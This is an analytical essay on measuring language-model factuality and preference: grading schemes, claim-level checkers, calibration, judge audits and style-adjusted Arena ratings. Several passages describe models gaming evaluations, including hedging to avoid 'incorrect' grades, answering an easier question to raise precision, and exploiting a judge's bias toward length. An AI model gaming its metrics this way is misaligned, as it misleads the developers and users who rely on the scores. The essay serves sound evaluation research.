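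Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever its confidence is above 50%. By their own formula the incentive is stronger, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For the new checkpoint, this threshold is about 24%. They also describe a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. The old checkpoint then gets 40 − 60p and the new one 38 − 22p, so the new one scores higher if p is greater than 1/19. Most users would probably accept slightly fewer right answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones, but the higher score doesn't mean that the new checkpoint has more knowledge.

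Differences this large occur between real models. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were both right on about 54% of the questions they attempted. But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Opus 4 only 35.5%, so GPT-5 answered 50.9% of all the questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for Opus 4.

Style affects these grades by changing whether an answer counts as incorrect or not attempted. Under the SimpleQA grader's instructions, if the reference figure is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" is not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. If a checkpoint has been trained to write "around" before numbers, some of its errors will be counted as not attempted, and its accuracy on attempted questions will rise.

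The grader's instructions also affect which responses count as incorrect and which as not attempted. Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times and read those on which the grades disagreed most. Grades were often inconsistent when responses contained extra information, approximate numbers or soft refusals. They rewrote the instructions so that the grader considers only the direct answer and marks a list of candidates as not attempted unless the response settles on one. The original instructions counted a very similar list as incorrect. This change alone would raise accuracy on attempts for a checkpoint that often lists candidates without settling on one. The shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) instead counts an incomplete answer as incorrect and one "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs the same instructions and the same grading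 model throughout.

The questions also have faults. When a third person answered 1,000 of them, Wei and colleagues traced 2.8% of the answers to real problems in the data, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. Errors in the answer key usually affect both checkpoints alike, so they matter less for a comparison than for the absolute score. Haas and colleagues also found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A narrow set of topics can make a model's gain look more general than it is.

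Three-way grading is still used in 2026, although there are now newer alternatives to SimpleQA. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,104 questions that a model has to answer from memory, and the best model tested scored 76.4%. Search has to be off in tests like these, because otherwise they measure retrieval instead of what the model learned in training. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when search is on.

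### Checking long answers claim by claim

Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. There is some reason to doubt it, because *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found more errors in the later part of a model-written biography than in the earlier part, and a test with one-line answers can't measure that increase.

FActScore splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is precision, the share of facts the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model responded to. Splitting matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. On biographies of 183 people, human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

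FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. The last is the hardest to accept, since it means a wrong cause of death counts the same as a wrong middle name. FActScore also ignores prompts the model declines to answer and doesn't penalize responses with few facts, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

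In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks claims through Google Search. SAFE first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and drops claims it classes as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran this procedure on five texts. It dropped 11% of the 211 claims, but more than half of those dropped were relevant. It also extracted overlapping claims from one text: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A writer who packs details into a sentence this way can get credit several times for one fact.

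Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it. The extractor reads the neighbouring sentences for context and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. Their task was to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce, so the result doesn't show that its lists are better in every respect.

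VeriScore then searches for evidence on each claim and labels it supported or unsupported, but an unsupported claim may still be true. When people labelled 320 claims using the search results, they found 55% supported, 42% undecided and under 3% contradicted. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported, so a score of 55% doesn't show how many of the other claims are false. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which unsupported claims the model made up.

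Style affects both the extraction and the checking of claims. Suppose the old checkpoint writes that a chemist "won the prize in 1987" and the new one writes that she "had a remarkable career." The extractor should skip the second phrase as opinion. If the date was wrong, precision rises even though the model has learned nothing. A vague claim that the extractor keeps may instead lower precision, because searches rarely settle it and it then counts as unsupported. Song and colleagues also noticed that supported claims resembled encyclopedia entries, while long claims about how events were connected tended to remain undecided. Training a model to write like an encyclopedia could therefore raise its VeriScore without making its answers truer.

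A model can also raise its precision by answering a different question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports this in an early version of a model trained on a factuality reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney, offered to discuss immigration law, and then gave many correct facts about it.

VeriScore is the best-established measure in this family in 2026. It is the main measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues also use it, on prompt sets that include LongFact and the FActScore biographies, so the older prompts have stayed in use longer than the older checkers. The original program is slow, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version.

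### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Precision alone favours short answers, since one safe claim scores 100%. Recall is meant to correct for this, but nobody has a list of everything that a good long answer should contain. SAFE and VeriScore use a target number of facts, K, instead. If an answer makes N claims, of which S are supported, then

precision P = S / N

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

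F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Suppose the old checkpoint's answer makes 40 claims, 30 of them true, and the new checkpoint's answer makes 20, 17 of them true. For simplicity, assume that the checker marks exactly the true claims as supported. Precision rises from 75% to 85%. With K at 30, recall falls from 1 to 17/30, or about 0.57, and F1 at K falls from about 0.86 to 0.68.

The new answer has the higher F1 when K is 19 or less, and the old one does when K is 20 or more. Song and colleagues set K for each type of prompt to the median number of claims across all the models they compared, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead. Under either rule, adding a few models that write long answers can raise K and change which of two other checkpoints scores higher.

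Song and colleagues point out that this makes F1 at K sensitive to length. Of two versions of GPT-3.5, the earlier one scored 56.0 on average and the later one 43.5. They attribute the lower score to shorter responses, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16 and might have been acceptable to a reader who wanted a short answer.

Chen and colleagues consider K semi-arbitrary and report precision and the number of supported claims separately. This seems better for comparing checkpoints, because a reader can see that precision rose from 75% to 85% while the number of true claims fell from 30 to 17. Reporting both numbers also helps distinguish models with similar precision. In the biographies Min and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Alpaca both had a precision of around 40%, but Vicuna gave about 46 facts per biography and Alpaca 17.

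### Expected calibration error

Precision and recall take no account of how sure the model was. Expected calibration error does. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, 45 of them right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, 20 of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. Researchers should report accuracy beside this error, since a well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. They should also count confident wrong answers separately, because calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence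 from underconfidence and some post-training increases the number of such answers.

Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways. They asked models to state it as a percentage, which the models consistently overstated. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer. The first method depends on how the model states its confidence, which training can change directly. The second seems safer, but it grouped answers by string matching, so a checkpoint that words the same answer in many ways would look less confident than one that repeats the same wording, even if both were equally sure.

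### Blinding and auditing the graders

Except for multiple choice and plain string matching, these measures usually rely on a model to grade answers or extract claims. The grader has a reference answer or search results, so its task is much narrower than judging which answer is better. It can still make mistakes, and these distort the comparison between checkpoints if one checkpoint's style leads to more mistakes or different ones.

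Suppose two checkpoints each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. The grader passes every correct answer, but it also passes 5% of wrong answers when they are short and 15% when they are long. If the old checkpoint writes short answers and the new one writes long answers, the old one scores 43 and the new one scores 49, a gain that comes entirely from the grader's errors.

Min and colleagues tested automatic versions of FActScore against their human annotators. One version, which retrieved passages and used a LLaMA model to check each fact, overstated ChatGPT's precision by 17 points and PerplexityAI's by 0.1. It scored ChatGPT higher than PerplexityAI, 75.4% to 71.6%, although the annotators had scored ChatGPT 13 points lower. The published error rate of under 2% applies to the best version for each model, and no single version was best for all three models.

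Blinding removes part of the risk. The grader shouldn't receive the checkpoint's name, and the researcher can strip out the markup and shuffle the answers, but these steps don't hide length or tone. Claim-by-claim checking helps with this because the verifier receives each claim separately, without the surrounding prose. However, the extractor still reads the whole answer, and its choice of claims may depend on how the answer is written.

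A human audit still has to measure the grader's error rate separately for each checkpoint. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. They say this was not a formal study. The result is reassuring about the grader in general, but it doesn't show whether the grader's errors would favour one checkpoint. The auditors should sample every grade from both checkpoints and assign their own grades before seeing the machine's. For long answers, they should also list the claims themselves, because checking only the extracted claims won't reveal any that the extractor missed.

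Automated judges agree less with people on harder material. In the part of the FACTS suite where models answer questions about images, Cheng and colleagues compared their automated judge with people who had marked contradictions sentence by sentence. The judge caught 78% of the responses that contained a contradiction, but only 63% of those it flagged had one. At these error rates, a difference of a few points between checkpoints means little unless the audit shows that the judge makes similar errors on each checkpoint. The main obstacle to human checking is cost. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography, and Chen and colleagues cite that figure to explain why their own study has no human validation.

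### Comparing checkpoints at equal coverage

Even with a perfect grader, higher precision could mean that the new checkpoint knows more or only that it leaves more out. The matched-coverage test distinguishes these explanations fairly well. The researcher ranks the old checkpoint's answers by confidence, keeps only as many of the top answers as the new checkpoint attempted, and compares precision again.

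In the SimpleQA-style example, the new checkpoint attempted 60 questions and got 38 right. To match that number, the researcher keeps the old checkpoint's 60 most confident answers. If the old checkpoint's confidence were unrelated to correctness, about 24 of these would be right, the same 40% as before. If it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, all 40 of its right answers would be kept, and it would beat the new checkpoint. If 38 of the kept answers are right, the new checkpoint is no more precise than the old one at the same number of attempts, and a confidence threshold on the old checkpoint would have produced the same result.

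If only 30 right answers remain, the new checkpoint is still ahead by 8, and leaving out the answers in which the old checkpoint had least confidence can't explain the difference. The new checkpoint may still have no new knowledge, because it might just be better at leaving out answers that the old one got wrong. The researcher can check by comparing the two checkpoints question by question. If the new checkpoint's 38 right answers are all among the old one's 40, training improved the selection of answers and not the answers themselves. If many are to questions that the old checkpoint got wrong, training added right answers, although a few such changes will occur by chance unless the researcher samples each question several times.

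The test also works on long answers, with claims in place of questions. The old answer had 30 true claims out of 40, so a random 20 would include about 15 true ones. If the 20 claims with the highest model confidence include 17 true ones, they match the new answer's precision of 85%. The researcher needs a confidence score for every claim, for example based on how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. High-confidence claims are often trivial, such as that Longwood House is a place, so equal precision doesn't guarantee equally useful content. Auditors can check this by rating the relevance of the remaining claims without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

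The result also depends on the measure of confidence. A poor measure leaves too many errors in the old checkpoint's trimmed answers, which makes the new checkpoint look better than it should. It is therefore sensible to test more than one measure on a separate set of questions and use the one that best ranks the old checkpoint's answers.

When the gain vanishes, it came from selectively omitting answers. Readers may still be better off, because they can't see the old checkpoint's internal confidence and so couldn't have discarded its doubtful answers themselves. Losing two right answers to avoid 38 errors is worthwhile for someone checking a drug dose, but perhaps not for someone collecting leads to verify later.

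## Votes and judge scores adjusted for style

Few developers have sets of rewritten answers to compare, but many have votes like those on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. Since 2024, the usual way to adjust such votes for style has been to measure style and include it in the regression that produces the ranking. The same method works when the judge is a model.

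### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model turns wins and losses into one rating per model. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. Now pick any reference model R, and let β_A be the logarithm of A's odds of beating R. A's odds against R equal A's odds against B times B's odds against R. Taking logarithms gives

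log odds (A beats B) = β_A − β_B

and converting the odds to a probability gives

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

An analyst estimates the β values by logistic regression. Each vote is a row with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right, and 0 elsewhere. Adding the same number to every β changes no prediction, so only differences between models are meaningful. Leaderboards usually set the average to a round number such as 1,000 and scale the values so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

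The chain assumption may fail because, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) note in *Style Outweighs Substance*, preferences between texts don't have to be transitive. Model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, which no set of ratings can represent. The larger problem for questions of truth is that β covers everything that makes people prefer a model, including its factual accuracy, politeness and use of bullet points.

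### Adding style to the regression

Li and colleagues added four style terms to the Chatbot Arena regression in August 2024:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, the difference is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

with length counted in tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The analyst then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes.

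Each style coefficient γ is the change in the log odds of winning that goes with one more unit of a style feature, for a given pair of models. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Chatbot Arena published in 2024. The coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 2 to 3% higher odds for each.

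The models' β coefficients are now adjusted for style and predict which model would win if the two answers matched on all four features. Suppose a new checkpoint wins 60% of its votes against the old one, a log odds of 0.41, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, or a 54% win rate.

In this example, the new checkpoint's answers are always longer by the same amount, so votes between the two checkpoints can't be used to estimate the effect of length. The 0.25 comes entirely from votes on other models. The new checkpoint therefore gets the same deduction whether its extra words repeat the question or supply a missing explanation.

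After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues suggest that the adjusted coefficients better reflect a model's intrinsic ability, but warn that the analysis is "still observational." Longer answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes credit for real quality. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials to test this.

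The result also depends on which features the regression includes. In 2025 Arena, the organisation that runs the site, added the number of emojis and a tone label. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each conversation and labelled the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for emojis and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

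Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to "roast" them and then rewarding the one that does. If so, tone is part of the task in those conversations, and a regression that controls for it as if it were only style will penalise the model that followed the instruction. Arena repeats the caveat that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. It is also unclear when to stop adding features to the regression, and each addition can produce a different "style-adjusted" ranking from the same votes.

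### Adjusting a model judge

The regression approach came to Chatbot Arena from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, they fitted

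P(m wins) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) g_x )

Here d is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for much less than the first. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, with g_x as the difficulty of instruction x. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. They treat length as a mediator and describe the result as an estimate of a controlled direct effect. They estimate a separate length coefficient for every model, which Chatbot Arena does not do.

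The method was tested by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. For Claude 2.1 the range shrank much less, from about 15 points to 12. The regression can't show whether the remaining range is leftover bias towards length or the concise answers contained less information.

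The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena votes were not adjusted, so at most the improvement suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than people do, and that correcting for this brought its scores closer to human preferences. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena users may focus on surface features over factuality.

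In the adjusted ranking, the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, while proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, rose. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

An adjusted score can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of mostly useless answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted rate of 25.9%. The only good answers left were about as long as the baseline's, so the regression attributed all the failures to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the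 raw rate.

A smaller version of this problem can affect honest comparisons. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, applied Chatbot Arena's style control to Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge and 500 difficult prompts. They ran one model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with different style instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Raw score | Style-adjusted score |
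|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

After the adjustment, asking for detail no longer raises the score, as the designers intended. But asking for markdown barely changed the raw score and lowered the adjusted one by almost 7 points. Perhaps the formatting instruction made the answers worse in ways the judge missed because of the markdown, or perhaps the regression deducted more for markdown than this judge had added for it. Either way, the model's weights, and so its knowledge, were the same in every row, so two checkpoints with the same knowledge can differ by several points after style control.

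### A larger test with French votes

The most thorough recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 French-language votes that chose a winner, covering 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Some users kept chatting after voting, so the researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood at the time of the vote.

They measured formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emojis), length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The formatting analysis used 137,113 votes. The analysis with every feature used the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements.

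On those 127,092 votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting. When it also included length and language, the increase was 11.0%, with a 95% interval from 8.8% to 13.6%. In an even match, 11.0% higher odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Long answers tend to have more of everything, including bold text, so the coefficient for each feature depends on which others are in the regression. In the full analysis, lists had no significant association with winning. Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and varied vocabulary, measured in a way that hardly depends on length, with 16.8% higher odds.

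The value of a style feature also varied with the conversation's length and subject. In the full analysis, bold text went with 15.8% higher odds when the user voted after one question, but only 3.1% after a longer conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people ignore bold text. In a separate analysis by subject, the estimate for bold text ranged from 15% for education to 64% for politics, though the intervals are wide for subjects with fewer votes. A single coefficient for bold text averages over these differences, so it may be wrong for the prompts a developer uses to compare two checkpoints.

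The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell by 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose by 43. The more heavily a model formats its answers, the more the formatting adjustment lowers its rating (a correlation of −0.98). This confirms that the regression works as designed, but not that the models that fell had been overrated.

To look for evidence on that, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that involve no votes. If style had merely distorted the ranking, then removing it should bring the ranking closer to measured capability. The main comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of how models do on benchmarks. These are rank correlations:

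| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting controlled | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

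Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, but none of the drops is distinguishable from no change. For the Epoch index, the difference is −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. With all controls, the difference is −0.081, with an interval from −0.199 to +0.005, which only just includes zero. Because the seven benchmarks share many models, their drops are much weaker evidence than seven independent drops would be.

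The result still casts doubt on treating an adjusted ranking as the true order of merit. More capable models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes a sign of quality. Even a clear drop wouldn't prove this, because more capable models might just happen to use more bold text. Voters with a shallow liking for bold text would then accidentally rank the models closer to their order of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the data can't separate bias from quality, and recommend publishing both rankings.

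These benchmarks don't measure truthfulness either. They mostly consist of hard questions in science, mathematics and programming, and none of them counts the false claims in a model's free-form answers.

### Judge scores and measured knowledge after training

Rankings of finished products compare models that differ in size, data and many other ways. Comparing models that started from the same base is a better way to measure the effect of post-training. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B and checked the judge's preferences against SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. They group its 152,380 test items into world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

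Supervised fine-tuning mattered most. Models did better on all three groups when their developers had used more examples and more varied prompts, with the largest gains in instruction following. Variety seems to matter apart from quantity, because models trained on large but narrow datasets did badly even in their own field. One trained on 400,000 mathematics examples scored 3.3 on the mathematics tests, against 13.8 for Meta's broadly trained Llama 3 Instruct. Only the Arena-Hard-Auto score didn't rise with the amount of training data.

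Preference optimisation had a different effect. Feuer and colleagues took three fine-tuned models and compared each with a version that had also gone through DPO. The arrows run from before to after:

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
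| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

In all three cases the judge's score rose, more than doubling for the Magpie model, while measured knowledge fell by 1 to 2 points. Style control might well have removed some of the Magpie model's gain. But even if it had removed all of it, the developer would have concluded that DPO made no difference, when the model had become slightly worse at knowledge questions.

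This evidence is limited because all three DPO runs used the same preference dataset on small models, and another preference method, ORPO, did better in this experiment. Feuer and colleagues also equate honesty with world knowledge, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model that knows less can still make fewer false claims by declining to answer more often.

The paper's claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is stronger than some of its own figures support. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, these correlations are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

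Feuer and colleagues also had each judge give separate ratings for style, correctness and other qualities. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. But each judge gave all its ratings for an answer together, so a high rating on one quality may have raised the others. A rewriting test, of the kind the next section covers, gives better evidence. A sarcastic tone lowered the best-scoring model's score by 96%, while one wrong fact in each answer lowered it by 13%.

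Huang and colleagues compared post-trained models using human votes and style control. They had ten AI agents each post-train the same NVIDIA base model for six days, then gave each agent the votes on its model and three more days to improve it. People compared the models without knowing which was which, and both rounds included NVIDIA's own post-trained version as a fixed reference.

After the extra training, eight of the ten models had moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the style-adjusted ratings. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the models that gained more votes did not tend to gain more on benchmarks (rank correlation −0.19). With ten models, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 can't be distinguished from chance, so a moderate link could still exist.

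The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its adjusted rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. Controlling for length clearly didn't cancel the benefit of writing more. That is reasonable if the longer answers contained things people wanted to know, but we can't tell from the votes whether those things were true.

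The style coefficients were unstable. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, while the bold-text coefficient fell from 0.22 to about zero. The coefficients for list items were 0.29 and 0.22, far above Chatbot Arena's 0.03. The intervals are wide because each round had around a thousand usable votes or fewer. A developer who collects a few hundred votes on two checkpoints will have even less data, and the size of the adjusted gain may depend mainly on whose coefficients were used.

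### Predicting preferences without reading the answers

An easy check on any set of preferences is the content-blind baseline, which measures how well they can be predicted without reading the answers. The analyst fits a simple model using only features such as length and the name of the system that wrote each answer, then compares its predictions with those of a judge that reads the full answers. If both predict the human votes equally well, the judge's agreement with those votes is no evidence that it checked any facts.

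Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Style over Substance* for EmoPrefer, a test about emotions in video. Annotators watch a clip, read two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it and pick the more accurate one. A model then has to predict their choice. Predicting it well seems to require watching the video.

On 1,625 pairs, a logistic regression that used only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the systems that wrote them scored 65.8 on weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained to judge the text scored 66.5, and one that also received video frames and sound scored 66.8. The intervals around these scores overlap. The regression scored 56.1 with lengths alone and 65.5 with system names alone, so most of its predictive information came from the names.

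A trained judge doesn't receive those names, but it can infer them. A simple word-frequency classifier identified the right one of seven systems 99.5% of the time, because each system has its own way of writing. Every pair came from two different systems, and win rates ranged from 32% to 79% across systems. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the style of the system that usually wins.

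To test whether the judges were doing this, Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs in which the annotator had preferred the system that usually loses. The trained judges picked the usual winner in 63 to 80% of these pairs, and most were right only 20 to 31% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. A judge that had compared the descriptions with the video should have got more of them right.

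Yang and colleagues note that the system that usually wins may write more accurate descriptions on average, so preferring it isn't necessarily shallow. The audit shows that a judge can get these scores without checking either description against the video, but not that human preferences depend only on style.

The same reasoning applies to style-controlled votes, because a Bradley–Terry regression uses the identities of the models compared and the length and formatting of their answers, but not the claims in those answers. The full Compar:IA regression picked the winner in 64.2% of the votes it was fitted to. After the style adjustment, a model's coefficient measures the remaining advantage associated with that model, whatever the cause.

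### What an adjusted gain is evidence of

The new checkpoint won 60% of its votes before adjustment and 54% after. It may make fewer mistakes, or it may only agree with users more often. If the votes, lengths and formatting are the same in both cases, the regression will produce the same 54%. A million more votes would narrow the interval around that figure without making either explanation more likely.

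A gain that disappears after adjustment is just as ambiguous. The new checkpoint may have corrected errors that voters couldn't recognise, or the adjustment may have attributed the effect of its corrections to length. In either case, it would be wrong to report that training failed to make the model more truthful.

The comparison measures how much a result depends on presentation. A fall from 60% to 54% means that more than half of the lead over an even split is associated with the style features in the regression. A careful developer would choose those features before seeing the result and publish the list with both figures. If the lead barely changes, length and markdown as measured are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tone, flattery and confident phrasing could still contribute to it unless the analyst measured them too. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that researchers should run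 an experiment that changes the presentation at random and keeps the content fixed.

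## Experiments that change style and hold content fixed

In the basic experiment, a researcher takes a finished answer, asks a language model to rewrite it in another style, checks that the rewrite makes the same claims, and gives both versions to the judge. If the claims are the same, any consistent difference in score comes from the style. Feuer and colleagues ran this kind of test with sarcastic answers. The weak point of the method is the rewriting, because language models often change more than they were asked to.

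### Why one rewrite is not enough

Suppose a judge adds 4 points for bold text and takes off 3 for typos. A plain answer with typos scores 50. A model told to add bold also corrects the typos, so its rewrite scores 57, and bold appears to be worth 7 points. The error is different if the original answer has both bold text and typos. That answer scores 54 and its plain, corrected rewrite scores 53, so bold appears to be worth only 1 point.

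Reber and colleagues saw signs in real data that rewriting an answer to change one attribute can change others too. They had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reverse it back. If only the sentiment had changed, the reward model's scores should have returned to where they started, but they didn't.

The RATE method compares the first rewrite with a second rewrite instead of with the original. In the example, the model turns its bold rewrite back into plain text. The bold rewrite scores 57 and the plain one scores 53. Neither contains the typos, so the difference gives the correct 4 points. Starting from the bold answer also gives 4.

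To write this generally, let R be the reward, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of answer y with and without the feature. For an answer that already has the feature, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an answer that lacks it, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of the first expression is the feature's effect on the answers that have it, and the average of the second is the effect it would have on the answers that lack it. The two averages can differ a lot, for example if a model mostly uses bold where it helps. RATE weights them by the number of answers in each group to get an overall effect. A developer who wants to know how much a new checkpoint gained from its own formatting needs the first average.

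Reber and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average under two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same pattern whether it adds or removes a style feature. A model that always corrects typos satisfies this, but one that drops a caveat whenever it removes headings doesn't. If the original has no headings, the first rewrite adds them and keeps the caveat, and the second removes both, so RATE counts the value of the caveat as a benefit of headings.

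The other assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes add the same amount to the reward regardless of style and content. For example, if the rewriter fixes typos, and typos lower a judge's score only in plain text, RATE will estimate the effect of bold on answers without typos, even though the checkpoint's own answers may contain them. The effect of style can still depend on the content, as it did in the crossed design, provided that the rewriter doesn't change that content.

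Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that should not affect reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Its rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, and the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

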